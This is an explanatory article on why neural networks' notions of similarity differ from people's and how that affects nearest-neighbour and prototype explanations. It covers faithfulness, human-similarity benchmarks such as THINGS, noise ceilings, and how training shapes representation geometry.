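# Why Neural Networks and People Disagree About Which Examples Are Similar, and How Training on Human Similarity Judgments Changes Example-Based Explanations

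## Explaining a prediction by showing similar examples

An example-based explanation shows a person stored examples related to the case that a machine-learning model is deciding. A program that labels a chest X-ray as pneumonia might display next to it an older X-ray that it rates as similar and that doctors had already diagnosed as pneumonia. The method is appealing mostly because anyone who works with X-rays can compare two of them, whereas nobody can read the millions of numerical weights inside a neural network. It assumes that the person will also find the two X-rays similar.

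*Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where the assumption fails. The task was to tell butterflies from moths in 200 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images. The classifier, a ResNet (a standard type of image-recognition network), reached 97.5% accuracy. For one test photograph, the closest training image by the network's internal measure looks dissimilar to a human eye, while another training image looks much more similar but is further away by that measure. So a user who wants to know why the program chose its label sees a poor match, even though the classifier is highly accurate.

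### From a picture to a point in space

A neural network passes its input through many layers, each of which produces a new list of numbers. The representation used here, also called an embedding, is usually the list from the last layer before the classification head, the part that outputs a class. A representation model $g$ takes an input $x$ and returns $g(x)$, a list of $m$ numbers. In the butterfly example, $m$ is 512. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, 512 numbers fix a point in a 512-dimensional space, so every photograph becomes a point. Training the network to predict the correct labels determines what all these numbers stand for together, without an engineer choosing a meaning for each one.

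Once inputs are points, "similar" can mean "close". The Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, extended to $m$ dimensions:

$$d(x,x') = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(g_i(x)-g_i(x')\big)^2}$$

Cosine similarity ignores how long the two lists are, as arrows from the origin, and looks only at the angle between them:

$$\cos(x,x') = \frac{g(x)\cdot g(x')}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(x')\rVert}$$

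The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries, and the bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths. A value of 1 means the arrows point the same way.

Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can disagree about which stored example is most similar to an input. Suppose the input is at (3, 4) and the stored examples are A at (6, 8) and B at (4, 3). B is nearer by Euclidean distance, at about 1.4 compared with 5 for A. But A is more similar by cosine, because it lies in the same direction as the input and so has a cosine similarity of 1, compared with 0.96 for B. The example shown to the user can therefore depend on the choice of measure, which the user doesn't see. If every representation is first rescaled to length 1, the two measures always rank examples in the same order.

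To find similar examples, the program computes $g$ for every training example once and stores the results. It then computes $g$ for each new input, measures the distance to every stored point, and returns the closest training example, called the nearest neighbour, or the $k$ nearest. Hüllermeier (2020), in *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, notes that mixed labels among those $k$ neighbours suggest an uncertain prediction. The procedure has changed little. *NObSP* (2026), a method for splitting a network's prediction into contributions, retrieves the $K$ training examples with the highest cosine similarity, although it compares lists of those contributions rather than the raw representations.

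### Justification, neutral decision support and prototypes

In justification, the user sees the model's predicted label and the nearest training example with that label. Because the program searches only within the predicted class, it always finds an example, even when the prediction is wrong. If the model labels a moth as a butterfly, the program still shows the nearest butterfly as support. The only sign of the error is that the butterfly may not look similar to the moth, and this helps little if the examples shown for correct predictions also look dissimilar.

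In neutral decision support, the program hides the prediction and shows the nearest example from each class, say one butterfly and one moth. The person compares both with the test image and decides. Liu and colleagues use the nearest example from every class to try to present the evidence fairly, not just to get as many correct answers as possible. A designer could push people toward the model's answer by pairing a close example from the predicted class with a deliberately distant one from the other class, but they regard that as a nudge or even manipulation. Neutral support helps only if people naturally pick the label of the example that looks most like the test image, and if looks are a decent guide to which example the network places closest.

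Some designs fall in between. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) describes a method for inputs unlike anything in the training data. The method retrieves the closest examples from the predicted class and the closest from other classes. The examples from other classes show what the input most resembles outside its predicted class.

Prototypes work differently, because the comparison with examples is part of how the model reaches its prediction. A prototype is a reference example that the model learns during training, and it can stand for a whole object or for a part of one, such as a bird's head. The best-known design is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built and tested on photographs of 200 bird species. It goes roughly like this:

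1. An image network converts the photograph into a 7-by-7 grid, with a list of numbers for each cell. Each list represents one patch of the picture.
2. The model holds ten prototypes per species, each a list of the same length. During training, the procedure replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a real training image of that species, so that a person can look at it.
3. For each prototype, the model computes the squared Euclidean distance $d^2$ to every patch of the new image and converts it into a similarity score, $\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The score is large when the distance is near zero and shrinks toward zero as the distance grows. The model keeps the best score over all patches.
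4. A final layer takes a weighted sum of these scores for each species and turns the sums into probabilities.

For a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the prototype of a clay-colored sparrow's head scored 3.954 and that of a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447, which counts in favour of the correct species. The explanation is a row of matched parts with their scores. Prototypes still have the butterfly problem, because closeness in the representation decides which parts match which prototypes. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on part-based prototypes, lists the gap between the model's similarity and people's as unresolved.

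### Near for the model, similar to the person

An example that explains a prediction must be near the input in the model's representation, because otherwise it reveals nothing about the model. The person must also see it as similar to the input, or they can't use it.

The first demand is faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) helped make this definition standard in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. They worry about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst combination in that case.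 They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies the model and so loses something. There is still no settled way to measure that degree, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes current tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions.

How faithful is a nearest neighbour, then? Partly, and it is possible to be fairly exact about it. In the common case the classification head is linear, so the score for class $c$ is $w_c\cdot g(x)+b_c$, with learned weights $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$ the scores can then differ by at most

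$$\lVert w_c\rVert\, d(x,x')$$

which means that a very close neighbour must receive nearly the same scores as the input. That is a real connection between the example and the prediction. But it only runs one way. With two classes, the predicted label depends on a single direction in the space, the one along $w_1-w_2$. In a 512-dimensional representation the other 511 directions have no effect on the label, and every one of them counts toward the Euclidean distance. An example can be nearest mostly because it agrees with the input on things that the decision ignores. Nor does such a classifier look anything up in its training data. Hüllermeier describes the neighbour search as a surrogate here, a stand-in for a model that decides by other means, and defends it on the ground that most methods do tend to give similar inputs the same class.

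The case for ProtoPNet is stronger because the model uses its similarity scores to make predictions, as Chen and colleagues emphasize. Jacovi and Goldberg would still want it tested, since they view "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs evidence like any other. They give the example of attention weights, which researchers took to be a built-in explanation of language models until later work cast doubt on this.

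The two demands conflict when the model and the person measure similarity differently, which can happen even if both attend to the same features. Suppose both compare insects by antenna shape and wing pattern, each scored from 0 to 10. The test image is at (2, 2). Stored example A has the same antennae but a different pattern, at (2, 6). Stored example B has different antennae but the same pattern, at (5, 2). The classifier's distance multiplies squared antenna differences by 9 and squared pattern differences by 1, because antennae separate the classes well. The person's weights are the reverse.

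| | Distance to A | Distance to B | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 4 | 9 | A |
| Person | 12 | 3 | B |

Both distances are sensible, and both A and B may have the correct label, but neither example is both faithful to the classifier and convincing to the person. If the explanation shows A, it is faithful, but the person sees an insect with the wrong wings. B looks convincing, even though it is more than twice as far away as A by the classifier's distance.

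Liu and colleagues reject the option of leaving the classifier unchanged and having a second model, trained to imitate human similarity judgments, pick the examples that explain its predictions. The second model finds the good-looking match in the butterfly case, but that example comes from a different representation than the one that produced the label, so the result is "persuasion rather than justification". This seems right by the definition of faithfulness, at least when the screen presents the example as the reason for the prediction. The objection wouldn't apply to a search tool labelled as finding similar-looking cases, because its results wouldn't be presented as explaining the classifier. The remaining option is to change the classifier's own representation until its nearest neighbours are also the ones people would pick, and Liu and colleagues tried this next.

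### Early versions and early warnings

*How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) traces the idea to two independent beginnings in 1999, before deep learning. In one, Rich Caruana and colleagues used a small neural network to predict whether patients would die of pneumonia. To explain a prediction, they computed the Euclidean distance between the network's hidden-layer activations for that patient and those for every training case, then retrieved the closest cases. Essentially the same procedure is still used today. Caruana and colleagues reported no trials with users.

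Shin and Park used the input features instead of the hidden layer. One of their methods set a feature to zero, recorded how much the network's prediction changed, and averaged the change over the training data. Features with a large effect got a large weight in the neighbour search. These weights are easier to interpret than 512 unnamed hidden-layer coordinates, and Keane and Kenny suspect this is why few people followed up the hidden-layer version for some years.

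Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, observed that a similarity measure can contain a good deal of expert knowledge, so novices may not see why a retrieved case is relevant. Their system varied the input's features slightly, fitted a linear model to the black box's responses, and used the coefficients to weight the features when searching for similar cases. They expected cases that better reflect the black box to be more convincing. That expectation is in tension with their warning, because a case can match the input on the features that most affect the black box's output and still puzzle a novice.

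Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, brought explanation by example to a wider machine-learning audience. He credited the method to Caruana's group and compared it to how doctors cite case studies to support a treatment. He classed it as a post-hoc explanation, one that a system produces after the fact and that may not show how the model works. He warned that tuning such explanations to satisfy users could produce ones that are "misleading but plausible".

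Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, warned that justifying a prediction by similarity can confuse or mislead when the distance "does not correspond to human intuition". Ross suggested having people mark pairs of examples as similar or dissimilar, then penalising the network during training for placing similar pairs far apart or dissimilar pairs close together, but did not run the experiment. Two years later, Hüllermeier added that default measures such as Euclidean distance typically fail to capture a meaningful similarity, and that a user who can't see why two cases count as similar will hardly accept one as an explanation of the other.

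Support for explaining predictions with similar examples came mostly from arguments, with little data behind them. Keane and Kenny screened 1,102 search results, read 90 papers in full, and found fewer than five that had adequately tested whether showing cases helps users understand a model.

The mismatch persists in widely used models. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, asked 115 people which of two pairs of words or images was more alike, and compared their answers with the cosine similarities of 12 embedding models. Seven text models agreed with people on 57% to 69% of comparisons. Five models that handle both images and text agreed on about 52% to 57%, where guessing would give 50%. The low scores may partly reflect the difficulty of the questions. The pairs came from random shuffling, so many comparisons had no obvious answer, and when exactly two people judged the same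 comparison, they agreed with each other only 53% of the time.

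## Measuring whether a model's similarities match people's

A basic audit takes similarity questions that people have already answered, computes the model's answers from its representation, and counts the matches. Counting matches is easier than determining the highest score the model could have achieved, or whether the questions resemble the choice a program makes when it picks an example to show someone.

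### Turning representations into answers

In the most common format, a person sees three items and picks the one least like the other two. To get the model's answer, an auditor computes the cosine similarity of each pair, sets aside the most similar pair, and takes the remaining item as the odd one out. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, define odd-one-out accuracy as the share of triplets on which this item is the one the person chose. If $o_t$ is the person's choice on triplet $t$, $\hat o_t$ is the model's, and there are $T$ triplets, then

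$$\text{odd-one-out accuracy}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[\hat o_t=o_t]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model represents an owl as the vector (1, 2, 2), an aeroplane as (2, 1, 2) and a cat as (2, −1, 2). Each vector has length 3, so the cosine between any two is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by 9.

| Pair | Sum of products | Cosine similarity |
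|---|---|---|
| Owl and aeroplane | 8 | 0.89 |
| Aeroplane and cat | 7 | 0.78 |
| Owl and cat | 4 | 0.44 |

The owl and the aeroplane are the closest pair, so the model's odd one out is the cat. Most people would presumably pick the aeroplane, since the other two are animals, in which case the model gets this triplet wrong. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

The two-choice format fixes one item as a reference $r$ and asks which of two candidates, $a$ or $b$, is closer to it. The model's answer is

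$$\hat c=\arg\max_{c\in\{a,b\}}\cos(x_r,x_c)$$

and two-choice accuracy is again the share of matches, but here guessing gives 50%. With the owl as reference, the model above picks the aeroplane. This format is closer to what a neighbour search does, because the search also compares many candidates with one fixed input.

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025), which collected 35,000 triplet judgments from each of 77 language models, treats the two formats as equivalent, but they are only almost equivalent. Someone who picks the aeroplane as the odd one out implies that the owl and the cat are closer to each other than either is to the aeroplane. That choice doesn't show whether the aeroplane is closer to the owl or to the cat, which is the comparison needed if the aeroplane is the image to be explained.

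Representational similarity analysis compares all pairs of items at once. For $n$ items, the auditor fills one $n$-by-$n$ table with human similarities and another with the model's. Each table is symmetric, so only the $N=n(n-1)/2$ entries above the diagonal matter. The auditor ranks those entries from most to least similar in each table and correlates the two sets of ranks. This is Spearman's correlation, and without ties it equals

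$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_{p=1}^{N} d_p^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

where $d_p$ is the difference between the two ranks of pair $p$. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. If people rank owl and cat as most similar, then owl and aeroplane (both fly), then aeroplane and cat, their ranks differ from the model's by 2, 1 and 1, so $\rho = 1 - 36/24 = -0.5$.

The table of human similarities often comes from a task in which people drag images around a screen until the distances between images reflect their similarities. Muttenthaler and colleagues used two datasets collected this way, each with 20 participants. One covers 118 photographs, or 6,903 pairs. The broad pattern of results across models was the same as with odd-one-out accuracy.

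### The THINGS data and the noise ceiling

Most odd-one-out scores for image models come from THINGS, a database of photographs covering 1,854 kinds of concrete object with English names. The first release of human judgments contained 1.46 million responses from 5,301 crowdworkers. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) raised the total to 4.70 million responses from 12,340 people. These responses still cover only a small fraction of the 1.06 billion possible triplets, and most of the triplets in the data have only one person's answer.

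Some triplets have an obvious answer, such as a cat, a dog and a candelabra. A knife, a table and a candelabra are another matter, and people split. A model gives one answer per triplet, so it can't match everyone, and the best it can do is always give the most popular answer. The noise ceiling is the score it would then get. If $p_{t,i}$ is the share of people who choose item $i$ on triplet $t$, the ceiling is

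$$u=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_i p_{t,i}$$

which is the formula that Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, apply to a related dataset. If 15 of 25 people choose the knife, that triplet contributes 60%. For THINGS, the researchers collected 25 answers on each of 1,000 randomly selected triplets and arrived at a ceiling of 67.22%, give or take about one point.

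The formula needs a good number of answers per triplet. If only three people answer each one and all of them guess, the largest share will average 63%, although no model could be expected to predict more than 33% of their answers. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, avoid this by predicting each person's answer from the majority vote of the others and averaging the accuracy. They got 67.8% with 30 people on the same 1,000 triplets, so the correction hardly matters for THINGS, but it matters a lot for a small audit with three or five answers per question.

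A raw score makes sense only between chance and the ceiling. With chance $c$ and ceiling $u$, a score $a$ has come

$$\frac{a-c}{u-c}$$

of the way. A model with 50% odd-one-out accuracy sounds like a coin toss, but it has come (50 − 33.3)/(67.2 − 33.3), or about 49%, of the way from guessing to the ceiling. The table applies this to some of the results of Muttenthaler and colleagues, with every vision model used as it came, without any fitting to human answers.

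| Representation | Odd-one-out accuracy | Share of the way to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16, trained on ImageNet | 37.0% | 11% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, trained on images with captions | 46.7% | 39% |
| AlexNet, trained on ImageNet | 50.5% | 51% |
| ViT-G/14, trained on three billion labelled images | 53.9% | 61% |
| VICE, learned from the human answers themselves | about 64% | about 90% |

These networks date from 2022 or earlier. VICE learns a list of numbers for each THINGS photograph from people's choices. It is not a vision model, so it can't produce these numbers for a new photograph, but its results show that a single fixed representation can get close to the ceiling.

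The ceiling of 67% applies to a model that gives everybody the same answer. When Hebart and colleagues repeated a triplet after 16 to 20 others, participants gave the same answer as before 86.34% of the time. Some of that consistency must come from memory, but the gap between the two figures still suggests that much of the disagreement between people reflects stable differences in how they see similarity. This matters if, for example, the explanations are for radiologists but the judgments came from crowdworkers.

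### Errors in reading a score

The baseline for a triplet test can be higher than one third. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on 500 THINGS triplets, and people's choice was in the first position 39% of the time, so a program that always answers "1" would score 39%. This matters for a chat model that receives a numbered picture, but not for cosine similarities, which don't depend on position. None of seven open models that answer questions about images, with up to 8 billion parameters, beat 39%. Of 23 closed models, including recent versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, ten did better than the best plain image encoder.

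Athreya and Malladi compare these scores with a ceiling of 86.3%, which is how often one person repeats an answer. That ceiling seems wrong, because the target was the majority's choice, and one person's consistency doesn't limit how well a model can predict a majority.

Small samples also give imprecise results. With $n$ independent triplets, the 95% margin of error is at most $0.98/\sqrt n$, or 4.4 percentage points for 500 triplets. Reducing it to one point takes about 9,600 triplets. The real margin is wider than this formula gives when the same few images appear in many triplets, because one badly placed image then causes many wrong answers.

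The audit should use the representation that retrieves the examples. For networks trained as ImageNet classifiers, Muttenthaler and colleagues report the better of two layers, the last one before the classification head and the class scores themselves, so their numbers can slightly overstate agreement for a program that searches only one of them. Fitting is a bigger problem, because researchers often learn a linear transformation of the representation from human answers and score the transformed version. Avitan and Golan did this for 20 vision models, and several came close to the ceiling with no clear winner. To test whether such scores identify the right model, they generated artificial answers from one fitted model, fitted all 20 to those answers, and checked which predicted them best. Even with 4.2 million training triplets, the model that generated the answers came first less than 80%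 of the time, and with 100,000 it did so less than half the time. A high score after fitting shows that a transformed version of the representation can predict people's answers, but it gives little information about which neighbours the untransformed version retrieves.

Asking a model in words is no substitute for measuring its representation either, as results on text make plain.

### Text and multimodal embeddings

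In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) used word triplets to compare how 32 language models and people judge which of two words is closer in meaning to a third. The human data came from 1,322 raters, with at least 17 judgments per triplet. Dropping ties left 2,539 triplets with a majority answer. For each model, they computed cosine similarities at every layer and reported the best layer.

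Models that had only been pretrained to predict text matched the majority on 59% to 82% of triplets. After instruction tuning, which trains models further to follow requests, the range was 77% to 82%. The average rater agreed with the majority 82% of the time. The best representations therefore do about as well as a typical person, including one from a model with only 450 million parameters. This result looks slightly better than it is because the best layer was chosen on the same triplets, which favours the models, and because a model that always gave the majority answer would score 100%, not 82%.

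The smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model scored 80% when judged by its representation, but only 44% when judged by its written answers to the same question in a prompt. Only the largest models in the study, at 7 to 9 billion parameters, did about equally well both ways. An auditor who asks a small model which words are similar could therefore badly misjudge what its embeddings would retrieve.

The study takes its title from one of the failures. Given *cat*, with *rat* and *meow* as candidates, most people choose *meow* and every pretrained model chooses *rat*. Both answers are reasonable, since a rat is the same kind of thing as a cat and a meow is something a cat does. The question didn't specify which kind of similarity counts, and explanations that show "similar" cases often don't either. The models' preferences were also a poor guide to when people would disagree. How strongly a model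 favoured one word over the other correlated only weakly (below 0.4) with how much the raters agreed.

Li and colleagues built the Human-Aligned Similarity Benchmark from the comparisons they collected between two pairs of items. Overall, text models agreed with people on up to 69% of the comparisons and multimodal models on up to about 57%. The multimodal models agreed with people on 58.5% to 63.5% of comparisons between images and 51.5% to 56.1% of those that mixed images and words. They did worst on words alone, where some fell below 50%.

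These scores are hard to interpret because people's answers agreed so little. Li and colleagues measured this agreement with kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.056 for comparisons with exactly two answers and 0.077 for those with exactly three. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) makes the general point that a raw score for agreement between a model and people is meaningless without a baseline for agreement among people.

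The rate at which two people agree gives a rough upper limit on how often any model can match a person. If a share $p$ of people prefer one pair, two random people agree with probability $\tfrac12+2(p-\tfrac12)^2$, while the best possible model matches a random person with probability $\tfrac12+|p-\tfrac12|$. Two people agreed 52.8% of the time, so $(p-\tfrac12)^2$ averages 0.014. The average distance of $p$ from a half is then at most about 0.12, so the limit is 62% or lower. A multimodal model at 56% would be at least half of the way from chance to that limit. But only 161 comparisons had exactly two answers, and allowing for sampling error the limit could be as high as 73%.

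The low kappas probably don't apply to the text models. The benchmark has 100 word comparisons with about nine answers each and 672 mixed ones that average fewer than one and a half, so nearly all the comparisons with just two or three answers must be mixed. It is less clear how much people agreed about the word pairs, so the best text model's 69% might be close to its ceiling or well below it.

### Coarse questions and close neighbours

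Most of these questions differ from the choice a program makes when it picks an example to show a user. A THINGS triplet contains three different kinds of object, drawn at random, whereas a program explaining why it labelled a photograph "moth" chooses among hundreds of photographs of moths.

Suppose the THINGS objects fell into 20 equal groups, such as animals, tools and food. Only about one random triplet in 400 would have all three objects in the same group. A model could therefore arrange the groups exactly as people do, scatter the objects at random within each group, and lose almost no odd-one-out accuracy. Its nearest neighbours would come from the right group but would otherwise be arbitrary. Representational similarity analysis has the same weakness. In one image set that Muttenthaler and colleagues used, which has three photographs of each of 48 kinds of object, only 144 of the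 10,296 pairs (1.4%) show two objects of the same kind.

The larger THINGS release provides direct evidence that the overall score misses fine detail. Hebart and colleagues learned one representation from the first release and another from the full data, using only the human answers, as VICE does. The extra three million answers did not improve overall accuracy, which went from 64.6% to 64.1%. But the representation learned from the full data better predicted people's similarity ratings within categories, such as among animals or among vehicles, on seven of eight separate datasets.

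Vision models also differ from one another in fine structure. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the similarities in 162 vision models into 50 dimensions per model, using 12 photographs of each THINGS object, and checks which dimensions recur across models. In the dimensions that recur least, about 71% of the variation was between photographs of the same kind of object. People usually found nothing in common among the images that scored highest on these dimensions, yet the dimensions contributed as much to a model's similarities as the widely shared ones. Two models could therefore have much the same odd-one-out accuracy but retrieve different moths, for reasons users would probably be unable to guess.

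Coarse similarity still matters. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) scored six vision models on coarse judgments, from THINGS and a newer set called Levels, and separately on fine visual judgments. Coarse agreement was generally lower than fine agreement. On THINGS, coarse agreement, unlike fine agreement, correlated with how interpretable the models were, with rank correlations of about 0.85. Six models is a very small sample, but a model that puts a moth next to a teapot clearly has a more basic problem than how it ranks similar moths.

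Random triplets also lack a query. Born and colleagues used data in which people saw one image surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like it. They turned these choices into triplets with the central image as context. When the central image is a deer and the triplet is a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, people reject the canoe because the deer draws attention to the animals. A model that didn't take the deer into account paired the canoe with the cart. Letting the central image change the weights in the similarity measure raised accuracy for every model tested, for example from 59.0% to 65.7% for DINOv2, a widely used image model. In a nearest-neighbour explanation, the input provides this context, so people should see it when they judge the candidates.

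### Checking the retrieved neighbours

An auditor can get around most of these problems by asking people about the neighbours that the program actually retrieves. A modest version might go like this:

1. Draw 300 inputs of the kind the program will meet in use, including some that it gets wrong.
2. Run the real search, with the same layer, distance and stored examples, and keep the nearest example from the predicted class.
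3. Choose three rivals from the same class: the 10th nearest, the 100th nearest and one at random.
4. Show people the input with the nearest example and one rival, in random order and without labels or distances, and ask which is more like the input. Collect five answers to each question, or 4,500 in all.
5. For each type of rival, compute the share of answers that favour the nearest example, and a ceiling by the leave-one-out method.

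A score near 50% against all three rivals would mean that, within a class, the model's distances are unrelated to the similarities people see. A model that beats the random rival but only ties with the 10th nearest can find similar examples, but its choice among the closest ones is arbitrary. This may be harmless if people also disagree about which of the two candidates is more similar, since either would probably serve as an explanation.

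Choosing rivals by rank can miss a much better match further down the list, as happened with the butterfly photograph in Liu and colleagues' study. To cover this case, a second question has people choose the best match for the input from eight candidates in the predicted class, some picked by a different model. People who guessed would pick the program's own choice 12.5% of the time. How often people prefer another candidate is probably the figure closest to what users will experience.

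Adding the nearest example from a rival class is useful for inputs that the program got wrong. If people prefer that example to the one shown to support the wrong label, the explanation gives them some chance of noticing the error.

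## Why standard training produces a different notion of similarity

A classifier can be almost always right while its nearest neighbours look wrong, because training scores its labels and not its distances. The usual measure of error in training is cross-entropy. For an input $x$ whose correct class is $y$, it equals

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{w_y\cdot g(x)+b_y}}{\sum_c e^{w_c\cdot g(x)+b_c}}$$

The fraction is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so the error falls as this probability approaches 1. The representation $g(x)$ affects the error only through the class scores, and no term in the formula compares one input with another.

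### Same predictions, different neighbours

Suppose an engineer multiplies every representation by an invertible matrix $A$, meaning one whose effect another matrix $A^{-1}$ can undo, and builds that undoing into the classifier's weights $W$. Then

$$(WA^{-1})\,(A\,g(x)) = W\,g(x)$$

so every score stays the same, and with it every prediction and the cross-entropy. The distance between two inputs, however, changes from $\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert$ to $\lVert A\,(g(x)-g(x'))\rVert$, which can change the nearest neighbour.

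If a classifier uses only the first of two axes, shrinking the second axis a hundredfold doesn't change its predictions, but it can change which stored example is nearest to an input. With the input at (1, 0) and stored examples at P = (1.2, 3) and Q = (2, 0.2), Q is nearest before the second axis is shrunk and P is nearest afterward.

| | Distance to P | Distance to Q | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
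| Original axes | 3.01 | 1.02 | Q |
| Second axis shrunk | 0.20 | 1.00 | P |

The predictions stay the same because the classifier's weight on the second axis is zero. If the weight were not zero, multiplying it by 100 would cancel the shrinking and keep the predictions the same. The shrinking can also change which example is closest by cosine similarity. If the input is at (1, 1), the closest example by cosine changes from P to Q. With the original input, Q stays closest by cosine only because that input lies exactly on the first axis.

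Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, worked out when linear maps are the only freedom. If two models give the same probabilities for every input, they also give the same ratio between the probabilities of any two classes $a$ and $b$. Taking logarithms, and leaving out the constants $b_c$ for simplicity,

$$(w_a-w_b)\cdot g(x) = (w'_a-w'_b)\cdot g'(x)$$

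For a representation of $m$ numbers, $m$ independent equations of this kind imply that $g'(x)$ is a fixed invertible matrix times $g(x)$. Having $m$ independent differences between class weights requires at least $m+1$ classes. A butterfly-or-moth classifier with a 512-number representation has only two of the 513 classes it would need, so most of its representation could also change in nonlinear ways.

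Even in an idealised case where the labels depend on a few underlying variables, training with cross-entropy recovers those variables only up to a linear mixture, according to *Complete or Sparse* (2026). A network might therefore represent both antenna shape and wing pattern but weight them arbitrarily in the distance between two examples.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, showed an extreme case of this freedom. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, then altered its hidden layer until the activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label of any training image. They also proved that two-layer linear networks can have nearly arbitrary similarities between examples even when they have the lowest possible error on new data.

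### Weight decay, initialisation and normalisation

In practice, training rarely leaves the scales entirely open. Weight decay, a standard part of training, adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Its effect is easiest to see for a single coordinate of the representation. Let $F^2$ be the sum of that coordinate's squared values over the training data, and $w$ the classifier's weight on it. Multiplying the coordinate by $a$ and dividing the weight by $a$ changes no prediction, but a penalty on both sizes becomes

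$$a^2F^2+\frac{w^2}{a^2}$$

This is smallest when $a^2=|w|/F$, so the penalty selects one scale. If the classifier doesn't use the coordinate, $w$ is zero and the best scale is $a=0$, which deletes the coordinate. In the example above, the penalty would shrink the second axis and make P the nearest neighbour. P is arguably the more faithful example, since its class score is closer to the input's. But if the second axis recorded wing pattern, the representation has lost a feature that a person would use to compare the examples.

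Weight decay penalises the weights that produce the coordinate, not the coordinate itself. Braun and colleagues showed that, in two-layer linear networks, minimising either penalty leaves only rotations and reflections free, and these don't change distances. When the penalty is on the weights, the resulting similarities depend on both the task and the statistics of the inputs.

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) reports a related result about cosine similarity in recommender systems. The models it studies are linear and predict what a user will choose by multiplying a list of numbers for the user with a list for the item. One common penalty applies only to the product of the two sets of numbers, so it leaves the scale of each coordinate free. In a model with as many coordinates as items, one choice of scales gives every pair of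 different items a cosine similarity of exactly zero without changing any recommendation. Penalising the two sets separately, as weight decay does, makes the similarities unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether these are also the most meaningful. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, since different layers may get different penalties, but their proofs cover only linear models.

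*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) responds that the problem lies in the training rather than in cosine similarity itself. CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, rescales every representation to length 1 before computing its training error. The optimiser then can't stretch one axis, because that would generally break the length constraint. Rescaling only after training doesn't fix this, because the arbitrary scales have already affected the angles. The argument is sound for a large and varied set of items, but it shows only that the similarities are well defined, and they can still differ from people's. CLIP ViT-L/14 trains this way, yet it agreed with people less often on THINGS than the much older AlexNet did.

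A network's similarities also depend on its starting weights. In the digit experiment, Braun and colleagues started from small random weights and got similarities that reflected the digit classes before they reshaped the layer. A network that starts from large weights can often fit its labels while hardly changing its hidden layer, in which case many of its similarities come from the random starting weights.

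If training with cross-entropy and weight decay continues long enough, the network's representations tend toward an arrangement called neural collapse. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reported that the average representations of the classes, measured from the overall average, approach equal lengths and equal angles to one another. The representations of all training images in a class also shrink toward that class's average, a property that *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) includes in its definition. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) proved that such arrangements are the only global minima in a simplified model where the optimiser can place each representation anywhere.

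With $K$ classes, the cosine between any two class averages in this arrangement is

$$-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

With 1,000 classes, the cosine similarity between any two centred class means would be about −0.001, whether both classes are terrier breeds or one is a terrier and the other a teapot. Images of the same class would all sit at one point, so tiny leftover differences would determine which was nearest. Real networks don't fully reach this state, but weight decay still removes the arbitrariness in the distances partly by moving them toward those of a space where class membership is the only kind of similarity.

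### Cues that predict the label but that people overlook

Training selects the network's features as well as scaling them. Any feature that helps predict the label reduces the error, whether or not people use it.

Some of the features that networks use to classify images are invisible to people. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues changed photographs very slightly so that a trained network misclassified them, for example by classifying a dog as a cat. They then labeled each altered photograph with the class the network had mistakenly assigned, and trained a new network on these photographs. Most of the labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network still classified ordinary photographs well above chance, so the tiny changes must have contained patterns that predict the class. Two photographs that share such patterns could be close in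 a network's representation without looking similar to a person.

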